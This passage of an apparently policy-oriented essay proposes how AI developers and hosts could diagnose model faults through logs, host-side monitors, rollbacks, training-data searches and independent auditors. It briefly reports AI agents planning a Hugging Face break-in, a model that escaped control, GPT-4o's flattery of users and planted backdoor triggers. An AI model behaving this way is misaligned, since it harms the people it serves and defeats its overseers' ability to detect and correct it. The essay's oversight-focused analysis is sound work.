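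A useful list of known failures would give an example of each, the versions affected and how often it occurs. The rate helps a host decide whether its own copy is worse than normal. If a developer reports that 2 per cent of tool calls fail, and a host finds that 6 per cent of 1,000 similar calls fail, chance can't plausibly explain the difference. If Moonshot had listed K2's habit of calling tools that weren't on offer, the vLLM engineer would have known not to look for the cause in vLLM.

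Ezell and colleagues want developers to record the training data, feedback and methods used for each new version, along with any changes to scaffolding and other components. Hosts would rarely need all of this. Developers could publish a shorter log of the behaviours they expected to change, and investigators could ask for the rest. Even with a full log, investigators may be able to identify only possible causes, as OpenAI found when it investigated GPT-4o's flattery.

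### During use

Ezell and colleagues recommend keeping logs for a default period, and longer if someone opens an investigation or if the agent does risky work such as making purchases. Each record would include the time, anonymous identifiers for the user and session, and the model or component involved.

Claude's routing error is a reason to add the server group, the type of chip and the version of the serving software to the log. Under the invented error rates used earlier, a customer without this information would have needed about 2.4 million graded answers from each period to detect the error at its peak on Amazon Bedrock. If the log had labelled the server group, the customer could have compared answers from the two kinds of server. About 22 per cent of answers from the wrong kind would have been bad, compared with 2 per cent from the right kind, so roughly 40 answers from each would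 have been enough. A company sending 10,000 requests a day would have had that many misrouted in slightly more than two days. A customer comparing dozens of groups would need more answers, but still far fewer than 2.4 million. The host could use a meaningless code for each group, so it wouldn't have to reveal the layout of its network.

A developer could also supply a monitor that runs on the host's machines, so that conversations stay there. Anthropic's monitor for Claude Gov works somewhat like this, although it scores only prompts. OpenAI believes that the monitor it now uses to read agents' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI is judging its own product in hindsight, but the claim is plausible given how openly the agents discussed their plans. The host would still need someone to handle the alarms. A monitor that wrongly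 flags one conversation in a thousand would produce 50 false alarms a day for a host handling 50,000 daily conversations.

Hosts also need to be able to reach a person. Covering all 168 hours of the week takes at least five people working 40 hours each. OpenAI now aims to notify its own staff within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting worrying activity. For the most severe alarms, responders should pause the activity if they can't confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A similar promise to hosts would have to name the people at each company who may exchange server names and credentials, and the person who can withdraw a faulty version.

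### After an incident

If a fault appears after an update, the quickest test is to run the previous version. A model with a trillion 8-bit weights takes about a terabyte, which is cheap to store. Keeping it ready to run costs more because the host needs enough chips for two versions, and the older serving software may have security holes. A developer could reduce the cost by keeping recent versions available for a few months and promising to restore older ones on request.

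If the fault seems to lie in the model, the developer could search the model's training data for the host. The host would describe the failure, and the developer would report how many similar training examples it found, when in training they appeared and what kind of source they came from, without sharing the examples themselves. For the language-switching fault in early versions of Claude Opus 4.6, it would have been adequate to tell the host that some prompts had been translated into English but their answers had not.

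The host would have to trust this reply, though the developer might search badly or have a reason to find nothing. If the fault is accidental, the developer usually wants to find the cause too, but in a dispute over an injury, somebody independent should repeat the search.

For serious incidents, Ezell and colleagues propose secure access programmes. Investigators could work on the developer's premises or use a special connection with partial or full access to the model's internals, with technical support. They would need the same model version and running conditions as in the incident. The METR investigation shows that a developer can arrange much of this within weeks, but that the model may no longer be available. Agreeing in advance to keep an isolated copy for investigators would solve that problem, but it would mean guarding a model that has already escaped once.

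### Secrets, attackers and privacy

Developers may worry that what they share will reveal how they train and serve their models. The risk is small for chat templates and sampling settings, but considerable for training data and raw reasoning. OpenAI dealt with this risk by letting METR read full transcripts on site and limiting what METR could publish. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of raw reasoning. The public version could quote only 30, so METR paraphrased others.

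The drawback is that the company under investigation controls part of the published account. METR acknowledges that it knew its conduct might discourage other developers from inviting investigators and that this influenced some of its editing decisions, but it stands by its conclusions. An investigator with a legal right of access would not have to weigh that risk.

Attackers could also use some of the shared information. Developers can publish details that would help attackers very little, such as a warning that K2 sometimes calls a missing tool. They can send more dangerous details, such as a phrase that switches off a safeguard, only to hosts whose identity they have checked. This works less well for open-weight models, because the developer may not know who hosts them.

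Checking identities takes time, which a company under attack doesn't have. If a developer gives incident responders access to a less restricted model within minutes, it will eventually give access to an impostor. Approving organisations in advance avoids most of this conflict between speed and security, and anyone who has not been approved can use a local model like the one Hugging Face used.

Users' privacy is harder to reconcile with diagnosis because the exact input is often the most useful evidence. Ezell and colleagues suggest redacting logs for ordinary reports and reserving full ones for investigators, but redaction can remove the detail that caused the fault. A host can often avoid choosing between privacy and diagnosis. It can first run the developer's tests on its own machines, then send only error counts and settings, and then send an invented conversation that fails in the same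 way. It would need permission to share a real conversation only if none of these steps was enough.

### Small developers, lawsuits and absent developers

A volunteer group can't staff a telephone line at night or receive investigators in a secure office. But it had to choose a template and settings to test its own model, so publishing them takes little effort, as does publishing a 4-megabyte file of reference outputs. The more demanding items could be reserved for developers with many users or models capable of serious harm. The maintainers of serving programs can also do some of the work once for everyone, as vLLM's maintainers do when they test new models before release.

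Lawyers may object that an injured person could use a list of known failures in court as evidence that the developer knew of the dangers. Ezell and colleagues note that uncertainty over liability already discourages companies from documenting incidents and sharing what they find. Legislators could prevent reports made for diagnosis from being used as evidence. If the protection also covered the underlying facts, a careless developer could shield itself by disclosing everything to an investigator. A narrower rule would protect only the report and let courts obtain the original logs. Hosts need similar protection, because their records may show that they ignored a warning or installed the wrong software.

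Most of these proposals also depend on a developer willing to help, and some open-weight models no longer have one. If the company has closed, a host may still find the recipe, the tests and earlier versions in someone else's archive, but probably not the training data. A developer could deposit its training records with a trusted archive when it releases a model, on condition that the archive opens them only after a serious incident. This idea is inferred from the case of DeepSeek-R1, which writes insecure code that nobody outside DeepSeek can fully explain. Depositing the records would be expensive, and copyright might prevent it for some of the data.

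A hostile developer could publish accurate reference outputs for every test prompt without disclosing a planted trigger. A host can still use such outputs to check its serving stack, but it shouldn't take them as evidence that the model is safe. To assess safety, it has to rely on its own red-teaming and scans of the weights.

### Diagnosis for many hosts

Few hosts have serious faults often enough to justify employing specialists in diagnosis. An outside body could serve many hosts and see patterns that no single host can. If 240 Bedrock customers had each graded 10,000 answers a day in August 2025, they would have reached the 2.4 million needed for each period in one day. They could have reported how many bad answers they found and when, without sharing any conversations. The main difficulties would have been agreeing on what counted as a bad answer and paying for the grading.

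Experts seem to want something of this kind. *AI Security Priorities* drew on the views of more than 20 leaders and specialists in industry, government and research. They ranked systems for sharing threat information and incident reports second in importance among ways to improve AI security, and sixth in cost-effectiveness. Playbooks for responding to incidents ranked third in cost-effectiveness. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, a company that sells audits and red-teaming, and they disclose that some of the recommendations could increase Irregular's business. The rankings concern security, but the same systems could also be used to report accidental faults.

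Existing organisations could each take on part of the job. Artificial Analysis already runs reference deployments and can help show whether a host's serving stack is at fault, but it has no right to see training data. A government institute such as Britain's AI Security Institute has experience examining models' internals, and developers might trust it with more information. But hosts in other countries might not trust it, and a government in a dispute with a developer, as America's is with Anthropic, would make a poor referee. Ezell and colleagues add that regulators may lack the technical expertise to analyse incidents in depth, and that there is not yet a secure system for sharing sensitive details.

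After the Hugging Face break-in, a letter of 30 July published by ARI (2026), an American AI policy group, called for a thorough investigation supported by independent auditors. Six companies have signed the White House accord of September 2026, each agreeing to hire an outside auditor by 31 December. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* names them as SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. The accord is nonbinding, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), and *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) notes that it has no penalties for missing the deadline.

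The auditors' task is to "monitor model safety" (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*). Under a broad reading, this could include investigating a fault that a host has reported, but each auditor will more probably examine the models and controls of the company that pays it. Such an auditor might find bad training data at the developer, but it would have no right to see a host's logs or serving software, and it would not have to help a host.

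The accord also does not cover many of the companies in the cases described here. Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba have not signed it, and neither have Amazon and Microsoft, which host other developers' models on a large scale. The six signatories have set dates in January 2027 for standards on internal controls and for reviews by their boards. They could use those standards to let auditors accept cases from hosts and, with the host's consent, examine evidence from both the host and the developer.
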